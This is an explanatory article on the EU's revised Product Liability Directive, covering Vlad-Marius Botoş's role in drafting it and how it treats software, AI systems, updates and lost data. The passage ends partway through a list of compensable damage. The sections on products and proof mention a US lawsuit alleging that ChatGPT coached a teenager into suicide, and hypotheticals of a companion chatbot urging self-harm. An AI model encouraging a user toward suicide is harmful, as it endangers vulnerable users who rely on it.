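# Vlad-Marius Botoş on strict product liability for software and AI systems

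## Strict product liability and Botoş's part in its reform

Strict product liability, also called no-fault liability, is a legal rule that makes a manufacturer pay for the harm its defective product causes, even if the manufacturer was not careless. The European Union has had a common version of the rule since 1985. In 2024 it adopted a replacement, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Two members of the European Parliament, Vlad-Marius Botoş of Romania and Pascal Arimont of Belgium, drafted Parliament's position as co-rapporteurs and negotiated the final wording with the member states' governments.

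If a bottle of sparkling water bursts when its owner picks it up and cuts the owner's hand, fault-based law requires the owner to show that the bottler did something wrong, such as skipping a pressure test. The evidence for that is inside the bottler's own factory. Strict liability removes this requirement. According to *New Product Liability Directive* (De Luca, 2023), a briefing from Parliament's research service, the injured person still has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect. Anyone is entitled to expect to pick up a bottle without injury, so a bottle that bursts is defective, but a crooked label does not make a bottle defective in this sense.

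However, the bottler owes nothing if it proves that the glass was probably sound when it left the factory. A shop worker may have dropped the crate later, for example. A court may also reduce the award if the owner was partly to blame, for instance by leaving the bottle in the freezer.

Before 1985 almost every member state required proof of fault. The standard example of where that failed is thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. Victims found it impossible to prove wrongdoing by the manufacturer, according to Omar Ennaji, a legal officer at the European Commission, in *Product liability*, PubAffairs Bruxelles' account of a panel discussion.

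### The 1985 directive

The governments responded with the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (1985). Its preamble presents liability without fault as the only adequate way to reach "a fair apportionment of the risks inherent in modern technological production". The directive defined products as electricity and all movable items, including those built into something else. It excluded farm produce and game until a 1999 amendment, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

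The directive covered death, personal injury and damage to property, but only property meant and mainly used for private purposes, and never the defective product itself. Property claims had a threshold of 500 ECU (the euro's predecessor), later 500 euros, to keep small disputes out of court. If the bursting bottle ruined a 300-euro carpet, the owner had no claim under the directive for the carpet. Injured people had three years to sue from the day they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the producer's identity. Their rights ended ten years after the producer put that particular item into circulation, regardless of what they knew.

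The word "movable" made it unclear whether the directive covered software. De Luca recounts that many lawyers took it to mean only things one can touch, which made it hard to classify programs and apps as products rather than services. Others disagreed, and Ennaji noted that the answer differed between member states. A person hurt by a faulty health app might therefore have had a strict liability claim in one country but needed to prove carelessness in another. The directive also judged a product's safety as of the time it entered circulation, which suits a product that stays the same, such as a bottle, better than a program that its maker keeps changing.

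### From proposal to law

Botoş sat in Parliament with the liberal Renew Europe group during the 2019–2024 term and handled the bill for the Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection. Arimont, of the centre-right European People's Party, handled it for the Committee on Legal Affairs. Both were appointed on 31 January 2023, according to the committees' joint report, published that October (European Parliament, 2023).

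By then the Commission's draft, dated 28 September 2022, was four months old. It already covered software, the digital services that some products depend on, and lost data. Botoş inherited these main ideas and influenced the reform by amending them and negotiating the result.

The two committees adopted their text on 9 October 2023 by 33 votes to 2. Botoş remarked, in Agence Europe's *Product liability, MEPs adopt their position*, that it included the key elements important to the various political groups. The roll call supports this, since the members in favour ranged from the far-right Identity and Democracy group to The Left. The committees then began talks with the governments without a vote of the full Parliament on the text. CCIA Europe (2023), a lobby group for technology companies, regretted the lack of a full vote.

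Negotiators reached a deal on 14 December 2023. Parliament approved it on 12 March 2024 by 543 votes to 6, with 58 abstentions. The governments approved it that October, and it was published on 18 November, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive*.

The revised directive applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The drafters first wrote "after 9 December", but the 1985 directive covers only products marketed before that date, so neither law would have covered a product launched on 9 December. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* fixed this by changing the 9 to an 8. Products already on the market stay under the 1985 rules, which give injured people up to ten years to sue, so new cases under those rules could arrive until December 2036.

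A directive also needs national legislation. Until a member state passes it, an injured person generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company. In its August 2026 survey, *EU Product Liability Directive*, the law firm Reed Smith counted only three countries that had finished legislating: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve more had draft laws, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along. Seven had taken first steps without publishing a draft, including Romania, Botoş's own country. The firm knew of no public steps in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

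### Botoş's public case

Parliament did not debate the directive on 12 March 2024, the day it approved it. The index to the European Parliament's *Verbatim report of proceedings* (2024) for that day lists the directive only among the votes, and none of the explanations of vote that members gave later in the sitting concerns it. Botoş's case for the law comes instead from eight sentences quoted in three press releases.

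Equal treatment is the reason he stated most plainly. After the December deal, he said in the European Parliament's *Deal to better protect consumers from damages caused by defective products* that the rules for new products should give people everywhere in the EU "the same rights to be compensated" for damage. He gave no example, but the split over software is an obvious one. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) pursues the same aim by banning national rules stricter or looser than its own.

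That ban has exceptions, and some governments are using them. Finland, according to Reed Smith, will continue to hold producers liable for defects that nobody could have discovered when the product went on sale, while Germany exempts most producers from liability for such defects. Finland and Sweden also propose making it easier for claimants to get a court to presume a defect, although the directive does not expressly allow countries to change the requirements for that presumption. Rights to compensation will still differ across the EU, though less than before.

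In a March 2024 statement reprinted by IEU Monitoring (2024), Botoş named a second aim, to relieve the burden on victims. The heaviest part of that burden is proof. The injured person still has to prove damage, defect and causal link, but the revised directive adds several presumptions. If a product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use and causes damage, the court must presume that it was defective, so the owner of the burst bottle would need to show little more than how the accident happened. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. Manufacturers can rebut any of these presumptions. Claimants can also ask the court to order the release of relevant evidence, and the directive removes the 500-euro threshold.

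In their joint explanatory statement, printed at the end of the committees' report, co-rapporteurs Botoş and Arimont opposed a general reversal of the burden of proof. They were willing to ease a claimant's task only where it was "highly likely" that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. The committees would have let claimants in complex cases show merely that a defect was possible. The final law used "likely", the word in the Commission's draft, which is an easier standard for victims to meet than the one the co-rapporteurs supported.

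After the committee vote, Botoş also said that people could turn to consumer protection agencies for guidance when building a case, according to *Better protection for consumers against damages by defective products*, PubAffairs Bruxelles' reprint of Parliament's October 2023 press release. The committees had wanted the agencies to give this guidance, but by December the negotiators had agreed only to encourage them to do so.

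In March 2024 Botoş listed "new commercial relations" among the things the old law had not dealt with. He did not elaborate, but the growth of online buying from outside the EU fits the description, and the revised directive addresses it. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also claim from the importer or from the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If neither exists, they can claim from the company that stored and dispatched the goods. If there is no such company either, a shop or other distributor becomes liable unless it names a responsible business in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of the injured person's request. For someone hurt by a cheap gadget from an untraceable seller, these rules may matter more than any change to the rules on proof.

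In October, Botoş described a balance between citizens' interests and "legal clarity for economic operators regarding software and the loss and corruption of data", and in March he said he also wanted a European approach to new products and technologies. He did not explain why companies should welcome clear rules that make them liable, but Ennaji argued that insurers tend to cover only risks they understand, so a firm that knows when it is liable will find better cover. Ennaji said this should help small companies too.

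The argument is plausible, but opponents drew the opposite conclusion from the same bill. In a minority position attached to the committees' report, Eugen Jurzyca and Kosma Złotowski, of the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR), warned that unclear definitions of damage and a shift in the burden of proof would reduce legal certainty and raise costs for businesses and consumers. The ECR Group's *Consumers may lose more than they gain from new liability rules* predicted more spending on insurance and lawyers. Their best point was their claim that the Commission's impact assessment contained no analysis of the overall net effect. Botoş's statements include no figures that would answer it.

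Botoş accepted that liability could discourage new products. In December 2023 he said that legislators had to act "carefully, to ensure a balance and encourage innovation". He and Arimont set out this concern more fully in the explanatory statement. They wanted a fair allocation of risk, which is close to the formula of 1985. They argued that common rules on compensation would protect consumers better and give companies more legal certainty, but that rules that overburdened companies would leave Europe with fewer innovative products, higher prices and less choice. The reasoning is that a manufacturer that expects to pay for more accidents either raises its price or stops selling the riskier product.

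Botoş and Arimont concluded that stronger consumer rights and an innovation-friendly regime "go together", but their positions suggest that the two sometimes conflict. They rejected a general reversal of the burden of proof and insisted on special protection for trade secrets when a court orders disclosure. Both are defensible compromises that protect manufacturers but somewhat disadvantage victims. The Commission must report by 9 December 2030 on the directive's costs and benefits and on whether companies can get product liability insurance, which may provide better evidence.

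In his eight sentences, Botoş does not argue for strict liability for AI in particular. He never mentions AI, and he does not name strict liability either; he speaks of adapting "the liability regime" and takes its no-fault basis for granted. In the March 2024 press release, Arimont says that the law "ensures that defective software, apps and AI lead to liability", while Botoş refers to innovative products and new technologies. The S&D Group's *New liability rules for defective products fit for digital age*, an October 2023 statement by Parliament's social democrats, also lists AI, along with software and faulty updates. Botoş's silence on AI does not suggest opposition, since the committee text that he and Arimont presented gives AI systems as an example of software.

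Parliament's press office did mention AI in 2023, saying that consumers would have a second layer of protection. Its October and December releases both referred to the AI Liability Directive, a separate Commission proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault when an AI system causes harm. The Commission has since withdrawn the proposal, and Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, describes renewed calls for legislation to fill the gap. The revised product liability directive will help only people harmed by AI systems that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The 1985 rules, with their uncertainty about software, still apply to systems already on the market. Anyone who cannot claim under either product liability directive must rely on national fault or contract law, without the help that the AI Liability Directive would have given. The definition of a product therefore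 matters much more than Parliament led the public to expect in 2023.

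## Software and AI systems as products

The 1985 directive left it unclear whether software was a product, because electricity was the only intangible product it named. The final text of the reform, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), still defines products as "all movables", but now lists digital manufacturing files, raw materials and software alongside electricity. A digital manufacturing file is a template from which a machine such as a 3D printer makes an object.

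According to the European Parliament's *Report on the proposal for a directive on liability for defective products* (2023), the committees added raw materials to the Commission's list and wording that keeps an item a product when it connects with another. Both additions became law.

The directive does not define software. Its drafters left out a definition on purpose, according to the European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026), an analysis by seven law professors. The preamble instead gives examples, such as operating systems, computer programs, apps and AI systems.

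### The argument for covering software

In 2022 the Commission wrote most of the argument for treating software as a product, and that argument remains in the directive's preamble. The Commission reasoned that software can cause damage when it runs. If the program in a hospital's infusion pump miscalculates a dose, the patient suffers the same harm as from a broken valve. The Commission added that software increasingly affects product safety, and that injured people should have the same protection whatever the technology involved. It concluded that the law should settle the old doubt by classifying software as a product, however people obtain or use it.

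The committees accepted all of this and stressed the last point by adding software, "irrespective of the mode of supply", to the paragraph of the preamble on what the law covers. The European Parliament's *Proposal for a directive on liability for defective products* (2023), a side-by-side comparison for the talks of 23 October 2023, shows that the governments' version of that paragraph did not mention software. The adopted paragraph includes it.

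Botoş did not set out these premises in his press statements. In the explanatory statement, he and Arimont observed that many products today are digital and "include embedded software", or software built into a device. The law covers more than that observation supports. Lawyers widely agreed that the 1985 directive already covered embedded software, because a faulty program made the device itself defective. The reform matters most for software that people buy or use on its own, and the case for covering such software rests mainly on the premise of equal protection.

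This is also the premise most open to challenge, because defects in bottles are exceptions, whereas the European Law Institute describes errors in software as constant and to a large extent unavoidable. If every error that caused harm counted as a defect, software makers would face a heavier burden than bottlers. The test of defectiveness prevents this, at least in principle, because a court must ask what safety the public at large may expect, and the public does not expect error-free software. However, nobody yet knows how many errors the courts will tolerate.

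### What counts as a product

Software is a product whether a person installs it on a device, uses it through a network or the cloud, or subscribes to it as a service. The Commission's draft mentioned devices and the cloud. The committees added networks and subscriptions, and the adopted law kept both additions. Whoever develops the software counts as its manufacturer, including the provider of an AI system under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The provider is broadly the company that develops the system, or commissions it, and markets it under its own name.

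The directive does not treat information as a product, so it excludes the content of media files and e-books, as well as "the mere source code of software", the text that programmers write. The exclusion of source code follows from the first premise of the argument. Reading faulty code on a website harms no one, because code can cause harm only when a computer runs it, and a running program is a product.

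The exclusion of information matches a 2021 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice refused to apply product liability to harmful advice in a newspaper. The European Law Institute applies the same idea to AI, using the example of a home remedy for a skin disease, a horseradish poultice that should be left on for eight minutes. If a social media platform merely displays a user's post that says eight hours, a reader whose skin is burnt has no product liability claim. If the platform's AILcomposes the recipe from several sources and gives the time as eight hours, the harm comes from the way the system works, and the platform is liable as its manufacturer. The institute takes the same view of a badly trained system that selects the one wrong recipe and hides the correct ones. Chatbots compose most of their output themselves, so their providers can rarely rely on the exclusion.

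A smart fire alarm that fails to detect smoke is an easy case. It is a physical object, and because its whole purpose is to prevent damage, a court must take that failure into account. The injured person can claim from the alarm's maker and, if the software made the alarm defective, from the software's maker.

Software can also be faulty when it isn't part of a device. The institute gives the example of an app that examines photographs of the user's skin and wrongly tells a woman with skin cancer that she need not worry. Under the revised directive, the app is a product and its developer a manufacturer. The woman would still have to show that the app was less safe than the public is entitled to expect, and the institute leaves national courts to decide whether people can expect such an app never to miss a cancer.

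Chatbots are harder to classify because they run on the provider's own servers. Software that a company supplies as a service is a product, despite the name, but an ordinary service is not, and the directive does not explain how to tell them apart. The institute suggests asking who uses the software. Someone who drives their own car uses a product, while a taxi passenger buys a service from a company that uses one. To apply this to software, the institute looks at four things:

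- who chooses this software for the task over other means
- who decides when and how often it runs
- who enters the prompts or other data
- who is first to check the output

A lonely person who talks to a companion chatbot does all four. The institute concludes that such a chatbot is clearly a product, so its provider could be liable if it urged a user towards suicide and the user was injured in an attempt. Lawsuits in the United States prompted the analysis, including one in which parents allege that ChatGPT coached their son into suicide.

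The four criteria lead to a different result for social media, where the platform decides which software sorts the posts and when it runs. The institute thinks that moderating and ordering posts may therefore be a service. But a platform that developed its own sorting software might still be liable as its manufacturer. This argument rests on a 2001 judgment about a defective fluid that one hospital made and another hospital of the same authority used to treat a patient. If the argument holds, the supplier would be liable instead of a platform that buys ready-made software. The institute doubts, though, that the Court of Justice would extend the 2001 judgment to software so closely tied to a service.

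As the institute says, all of this is tentative until the Court of Justice rules. The institute's reading of chatbots seems sound, because the preamble expressly includes AI systems and software used over the internet, but its reading of social media is much less certain.

### The dispute over standalone software

Some members wanted to exclude standalone software. On 4 May 2023 Eugen Jurzyca of Slovakia proposed that the directive should not apply to damage from standalone software and that only embedded software should count as a product, according to *Activities of Eugen JURZYCA related to 2022/0302(COD)* on Parltrack, a website that tracks Parliament's work. He said he wanted to avoid hampering innovation. He also wanted to exempt "new innovative software" but did not define the term, so almost any developer could have claimed the exemption.

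Kosma Złotowski of Poland signed the same amendments. Parltrack's *Activities of Kosma ZŁOTOWSKI related to 2022/0302(COD)* lists one more, which would have exempted software made by firms in the smallest size class for its first five years on the market if consumers were warned.

The Socialists and Democrats, by contrast, wanted stand-alone software covered. René Repasi, one of their negotiators, proposed naming "stand alone software" in the preamble, according to Parltrack's *Activities of René REPASI related to 2022/0302(COD)*. After the committee vote, the S&D Group said it had led the opposition to the right's resistance on this point. It argued that nobody could justify compensating people for damage from a smart fire alarm but not from a faulty computer program.

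The comparison is persuasive. Jurzyca and Złotowski's wording would have covered the skin cancer app if it came inside a handheld scanner, but not if the same software ran on the patient's own phone. That distinction has nothing to do with how badly the patient is hurt or who could have prevented the injury, and it would have given companies a reason to separate their software from their hardware. The directive requires compensation only for the kinds of damage it lists, so makers of standalone programs have little to fear if, as a defender of the exclusion could argue, most of those programs never injure anyone.

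The committees rejected the exclusion. Jurzyca voted against their text, as did Miroslav Radačovský, a Slovak member outside the political groups. Złotowski does not appear in the record of the vote, but he and Jurzyca signed the minority position, in which they warned about costs and legal certainty. They wanted only well-justified changes to the 1985 directive because an official evaluation had found it effective on the whole, and they complained that the Commission's impact assessment did not clearly explain the scale of the problem.

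According to the committee text, about 60 per cent of claims over defective products succeeded between 2000 and 2016, which suggests that the old law worked reasonably well. Of the claims that failed, 53 per cent did so because it was difficult to prove the defect or its link with the damage, which suggests that the rules on proof were the right ones to change. Neither figure is specific to software. Jurzyca and Złotowski were right that the evidence was thin, but the case for covering standalone software rests more on consistency than on numbers, and their minority position does not answer that argument.

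### Concessions to software makers

The committees did not ignore the worry about innovation. They included three concessions to software makers, and the final law treated each differently.

Free and open-source software, which anyone may use, study, change and pass on, got the strongest protection. The Commission had mentioned an exemption only in the preamble. The committees moved it into the binding articles and exempted all such software unless the supplier asked for a price, or for personal data for any purpose other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. The adopted law also has a binding exemption, but it covers only software that people develop or supply "outside the course of a commercial activity". Asking for a price or for personal data still counts as commercial. The adopted wording may be narrower because a court could find that a company acts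 commercially when it gives away an open-source program to attract customers for its paid products. The committee text would have exempted that company.

If a manufacturer builds a volunteer's free software into a commercial product, the manufacturer is liable for defects in the software and the volunteer is not. This was the committees' position and is the rule in the adopted law. It is sensible because the manufacturer earns money from the product and can test the software before using it.

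The committees proposed fully exempting small software firms whenever another business was liable for the same damage. EU rules define a small firm as one with fewer than 50 employees and at most 10 million euros in turnover or assets. Suppose a five-person company writes the detection software for a fire alarm, and someone is injured because the alarm fails. Under the committee text, the injured person could have claimed only from the alarm's maker, even if that maker had gone bankrupt.

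The adopted law removes this risk to victims by making the small company liable to the injured person like any other manufacturer. But the company and the alarm's maker can agree in advance that if the maker has to pay compensation, it will not try to recover the money from the company. Small firms therefore have to bargain for this protection. A small firm with a much larger customer may struggle to get such a promise, and the promise does not help if the victim sues the small firm directly.

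The committees' remaining concession was that courts should consider what the developer had meant the software for. Software that is normally harmless can become dangerous in a product that must meet higher safety expectations. A simple timer program, for example, might be adequate for a kitchen appliance but not for a ventilator. The adopted law dropped this concession. Courts must still consider a product's intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable use, and the maker of a component can escape liability by proving that the design of the larger product, or its manufacturer's instructions, caused the defect. The timer's developer might therefore still have a defence, but proving what the timer was originally meant for would not be enough.

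### Proving a defect in an AI system

Classifying an AI system as a product does little to help a victim who cannot prove that it was defective. Maria-Manuel Leitão-Marques, another negotiator for the Socialists and Democrats, said in the S&D Group's statement that proving a defect in software or AI would in practice be impossible under the old rules, because consumers lack an IT specialist's knowledge. She gave the example of software that malfunctions while helping a driver to park.

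Suppose such a system uses AI and steers the car into a pedestrian, who sues the manufacturer. If the pedestrian presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, perhaps a video of the accident and proof that the system was on, the manufacturer must disclose the relevant evidence it holds, such as test results and records of the system's operation. It may also have to compile new documents, and the court can require it to present them in a form that is easy to understand. Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets by, for example, allowing only redacted documents or limiting who attends the hearing.

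Jurzyca and Złotowski wanted to ban the disclosure of source code. The adopted law contains no such ban, although a court may still decide that a claimant does not need the code. According to the European Law Institute, the definition of a defect does not require anyone to examine the source code. The pedestrian can point to what the system did without finding the faulty line of code.

The court must presume that the system was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose what it should, or if the system did not comply with a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. Lacking a legally required logging function is one such breach, so a manufacturer cannot benefit from having kept no records. Once a defect is established, the court must also presume that it caused the damage if such a defect typically causes damage of that kind.

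The pedestrian may receive thousands of pages of records and still be unable to explain why the AI turned the wheel. The presumption for complex cases is meant for this situation. The pedestrian has to argue that proof is excessively difficult, but does not have to prove the difficulty or explain how the AI works. The pedestrian must still show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely, depending on which is difficult to prove. The manufacturer can respond with evidence, for instance that the driver had overridden the system.

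The directive sets no percentages, but rough numbers illustrate the difference between "possible", "likely" and "highly likely". If the evidence suggests a 20 per cent chance of a defect, the pedestrian might have succeeded under the committee text. At 60 per cent, the pedestrian should succeed under the adopted law but could fail under the co-rapporteurs' standard. The committees also required only a possibility that the product contributed to the damage, while the Commission's draft required proof that it did. The adopted law omits the Commission's requirement.

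That standard, which required claimants to show that a defect was highly likely, would hardly have made their task easier. The European Parliament and Council note in the preamble that national courts often demand a high degree of probability already, and that doing so in complex cases would undermine the right to compensation. The co-rapporteurs' wording was close to that of Jurzyca and Złotowski, who wanted claimants to show that a defect was "very likely".

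The co-rapporteurs had reason for caution because a defect is nearly always possible in complex software. The committees' standard could therefore have come close to the reversal that Botoş and Arimont opposed and the minority position warned about. The adopted standard avoids such a reversal by requiring claimants to produce evidence that points to a defect, while still giving them real help.

Onişor (2025) emphasises in *Evolving Risks, Shifting Liability* that Romanian courts will need to adapt to the new tools of evidence and to more technical disputes.

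The presumptions also do not resolve a difficulty with causation in chatbot cases. When a chatbot encourages a user to attempt suicide, the user's own act directly causes the injury, and other causes, such as bullying, may have contributed. The European Law Institute points out that the directive does not settle whether a manufacturer is responsible for such harm. That depends on national law, which varies considerably. Two families with the same evidence against the same chatbot could therefore get different results in different countries, despite the equal rights to compensation that Botoş promised.

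## Software updates and digital services as parts of a product

The 1985 directive suited goods such as bottles because their makers cannot inspect or repair them after sale. For the same reason, it was fair to let a bottler avoid liability by proving that a defect probably arose later, for example by pointing to scratches that suggested rough handling in the shop.

With software, this defence could protect the company that caused the defect. Suppose a car has sound brakes when it goes on sale, and two years later the carmaker sends out an update that makes the car take longer to stop. The defect arose after the sale, so on a literal reading the carmaker has a defence. The revised directive keeps the defence but restricts it because, as the European Parliament and Council note in the preamble, digital technology lets manufacturers control products after sale. A manufacturer cannot use the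 defence if the defect is due to any of these things and the thing is within its control:

- a related service
- software, including updates and upgrades
- a lack of updates or upgrades needed to keep the product safe
- a substantial modification of the product

The Commission's draft already had the exceptions for services, software and missing updates. The governments added the one for substantial modifications, according to the European Parliament's side-by-side comparison of the drafts.

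Botoş helped negotiate these rules but did not discuss them in his press statements. His joint explanatory statement with Arimont does not mention updates or related services either.

### Related services, components and control

A related service is a digital service so closely tied to a product that the product could not perform one of its functions without it. The preamble's examples include a voice assistant that controls other devices and a service that regulates the temperature of a smart fridge. The directive does not cover services in general, but it makes an exception for related services because they affect a product's safety as much as its physical parts do.

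A component is any item, physical or not, that forms part of a product or connects with it, including raw materials and related services. In the Commission's draft and the committee text, an item was a component only if the manufacturer added it or controlled its addition. The adopted law puts this condition in the rules on who is liable instead of in the definition, so a manufacturer is still not liable for components that others add without its consent.

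A manufacturer controls a component, update or modification if it provides the item itself, or if it authorises or consents to someone else providing it. It also keeps control of a product for as long as it can supply software updates, directly or through another company.

The drafters disagreed about how much involvement should count as control. Under the Commission's preamble, a manufacturer had control if it "recommends" another company's service or otherwise influences its supply. In their report, published by the European Parliament, the committees changed "recommends" to "authorises", and in the binding definition they required that the manufacturer "explicitly authorises or consents to" what the other company does. But they left the words about influence in the preamble, so their text was not entirely consistent.

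The adopted law drops both "explicitly" and the words about influence. It also includes the clarification from the governments' version that a manufacturer does not consent merely by making a connection technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to prohibit a service. This seems fair, since a company that recommends a service usually has no power to test or repair it. But a manufacturer that presents another company's service as part of its own product has control, even without a formal authorisation.

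### A failed traffic feed

Suppose a car's built-in navigation system depends on live traffic data that the carmaker buys from a specialist company. The data doesn't show that roadworks have made a street one-way, so the system directs the driver down it the wrong way, and the car hits a cyclist.

The car's traffic data feed is a related service because the car could not plan routes around current traffic without it. The directive's preamble gives this example. Traffic data is information, which the directive does not treat as a product, but the feed still counts as a component of the car.

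The feed is also within the carmaker's control, since the carmaker chose it and built it into the navigation system. The carmaker is therefore liable if the failure made the car defective, and proof that the feed worked perfectly on the day of sale is no defence. The data company is probably liable too. The directive makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable and counts a related service as a component, although the rule on manufacturers does not name service providers. The cyclist could claim the full amount from either company, and the one that pays could try to recover a share from the other.

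The cyclist must still prove that the car was less safe than the public is entitled to expect. The carmaker would no doubt reply that drivers should obey road signs whatever the navigation system shows. If the court nevertheless finds a defect, the driver's carelessness does not reduce the carmaker's liability to the cyclist. If the driver claims for an injury, the court can reduce or refuse compensation because of that carelessness.

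The result changes if the feed stops because the mobile network fails. Internet access is not a related service because carmakers cannot control it. However, a car that becomes unsafe when it loses its connection may itself be defective. A system that keeps giving outdated directions without warning the driver might be an example.

Suppose the driver follows a navigation app on a phone connected to the car's screen instead of the built-in system. The carmaker allowed the connection and perhaps recommended the app, but neither amounts to consent. The cyclist would have to claim from the app's developer, because the app is itself a product and the traffic data is its related service. Under the Commission's wording, a recommendation might have made the carmaker liable as well.

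The carmaker would be liable alongside the developer if it had advertised the app as a feature of the car. The preamble gives a similar example, a smart television sold as including a video app that the buyer must download from another company's website.

The directive leaves a gap if the driver replaces only the data, by subscribing to a different feed for the built-in system without the carmaker's consent. The carmaker does not control that feed, and its supplier sells a service rather than a product. The cyclist may then have no claim under the directive for the feed's failure and would have to rely on national law.

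### Updates and learning after sale

A carmaker whose update weakens a car's brakes is liable under the revised directive, because the update was within its control. The same applies if another company wrote the update and the carmaker agreed to its release. If the owner installs unauthorised software that weakens the brakes, the carmaker can argue that the defect arose later and outside its control. Releasing a better version does not in itself prove that the previous one was defective, so manufacturers need not hold back improvements for fear of admitting a fault.

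A missing update can be as dangerous as a faulty one. Attackers might find a new way to switch on an internet-connected oven and start a fire that damages the kitchen. If the manufacturer never fixed the weakness, it cannot defend itself by arguing that the oven was safe when it went on sale, and the attacker's part in the fire does not reduce its liability.

The directive does not oblige anyone to provide updates, although other laws may. A manufacturer that stops issuing them owes compensation only if the product becomes less safe than people are entitled to expect, or than the law requires, and this causes damage. De Luca's description of the lack of updates as a form of defect therefore needs some qualification.

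The governments' wording on control matters a great deal here. In the committees' preamble, a product stayed within the manufacturer's control after sale to the extent that the manufacturer "decides to supply" updates. An oven maker could have argued that it gave up control by deciding to stop supplying them. The committees partly prevented this by denying the defence to a company that failed to provide a legally required update. The adopted law deals with the problem more fully, because a manufacturer that can supply updates has control whether or not it chooses to.

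If the manufacturer does release a fix but the oven's owner never installs it, the manufacturer can use the defence for a weakness that arose after sale, because the preamble treats installation by the owner as beyond the manufacturer's control. A court can also reduce or refuse the owner's compensation if the owner was negligent in not installing the fix.

A guest burned in the fire did nothing wrong, but the guest's claim could depend on when the oven became defective. If the oven became unsafe only after sale, the manufacturer's defence seems to apply against the guest too. If the oven was already defective when it went on sale, the manufacturer cannot use that defence, and the owner's negligence does not reduce the guest's claim. The committees would have considered whether the owner had the technical knowledge to install the update. The adopted law drops that wording, but a court could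 still consider the owner's abilities when deciding whether the owner was negligent.

AI systems can change without any update. Suppose a robot lawnmower learns from experience how to cut a garden faster, starts taking a shortcut across a path and injures a child. The court must consider how the mower's ability to learn affects its safety. The preamble adds that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes.

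The later-defect defence fails because the learning software came from the manufacturer and is within its control. This is one of the directive's clearest rules for AI. Without it, the more a system changed after sale, the easier it would be for its maker to avoid liability. The child's lawyers could also argue that the defect existed from the start, because a safe design would have prevented the mower from learning to cross the path.

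A manufacturer's continued control over a product also affects the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, because the directive refers to scientific knowledge at the time of sale or while the manufacturer had control. A lawnmower company that can still send updates may therefore have to keep up with research on its product's risks.

### Substantial modification and the ten-year limit

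Some changes, called substantial modifications, are so extensive that the law treats the result as a new product. Product safety rules often determine which changes qualify. Where they set no threshold, a change is substantial if it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of an existing one or increases the risk. The committees and the governments had proposed almost identical definitions.

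An update that fixes a spelling mistake on a car's screen is clearly not a substantial modification. One that lets the car steer itself might be, if the carmaker had not foreseen this when it first assessed the risks. An AI system's continuous learning can also be a substantial modification.

If another company makes such a modification without the original manufacturer's consent and then puts the product on the market, that company becomes liable as a manufacturer. It can avoid liability by proving that the damage came from a part it did not affect. Companies that carry out ordinary repairs are not liable under the directive.

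A substantial modification also restarts the ten-year limit on claims, but a lesser update does not. Suppose a car goes on the market in January 2027, a minor update in January 2035 introduces a fault, and the fault causes a crash in June 2037. Under the adopted law, the right to claim for a defect in the car would have expired in January 2037. If the update had instead been a substantial modification, the right would last until January 2045.

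The committee text was confusing on this point. Under one sentence, the ten years ran from the last update that caused the damage, or from the date when the manufacturer should have released an update to meet safety rules. This suggested that the victim of the 2037 crash could sue. But the next sentence said that an update short of a substantial modification "shall not trigger or restart" the period, which suggested the opposite.

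The adopted rule is clearer but can be harsh on people who use old products. If a carmaker sends out a dangerous minor update in a car's eleventh year, it could argue that the time for any claim has passed. The victim might reply that the update is software, and therefore a separate product with its own ten years. Under the preamble, minor updates do not affect the period for "the original product", but the preamble does not address this argument, so the courts may have to decide it.

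The definition of substantial modification could also let manufacturers avoid restarting the period for claims. Where safety rules set no threshold, a carmaker that included self-driving in its initial risk assessment could later add it without making a substantial modification. This may encourage companies to think about risks early, but it leaves victims less time to claim after a major upgrade.

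### Industry's objections

After the committee vote, CCIA Europe called for more safeguards for software developers concerning updates. About a month into the final negotiations, the Disruptive Competition Project's blog post *Product Liability Directive* argued that liability should last only for a program's intended lifecycle, since people tend to use a game for a much shorter time than an operating system. It also argued that companies should have to provide updates only for a reasonable product lifetime.

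The committees partly did this by limiting the exceptions for software and missing updates to the product's "reasonably expected lifespan". The adopted law removed that limit. It mentions a product's expected lifespan only in the preamble, as one factor courts should consider when deciding how much safety the public may expect. An oven maker that ends support after five years could therefore still be liable in the eighth year, especially if people normally keep ovens for longer.

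This is a cost to manufacturers, but the alternative would have let them shorten their liability by declaring a short intended lifecycle. According to the blog post, the rules under negotiation would raise liability insurance premiums by an average of 25 per cent. That figure is for the whole reform, so it does not show how much the rules on updates would cost.

Industry largely got what it wanted on the ten-year limit on liability. The Disruptive Competition Project did not want updates to restart the period, and under the adopted law only substantial modifications restart it.

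It was less successful in demanding that users install the relevant updates before they could hold a developer liable. The adopted law lets courts reduce or refuse compensation to people who negligently fail to install an update, but it doesn't require installation before someone can make a claim. A strict requirement would have been unfair to someone who never received the update, or whose injury had nothing to do with the problem it fixed.

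## Lost or corrupted data as damage, and the losses left out

A faulty update can erase every photograph on a phone without hurting anyone or breaking the phone. The 1985 directive offered little help in such a case because it covered only death, personal injury and damage to private property. The revised directive adds the destruction or corruption of data.

### What the law compensates

The list of damage in the final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council on liability* (2024), is closed. A person can claim for:

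- death or personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health
- damage to property, except the defective product itself, a product that its own defective component damaged, and anything the owner uses only for work
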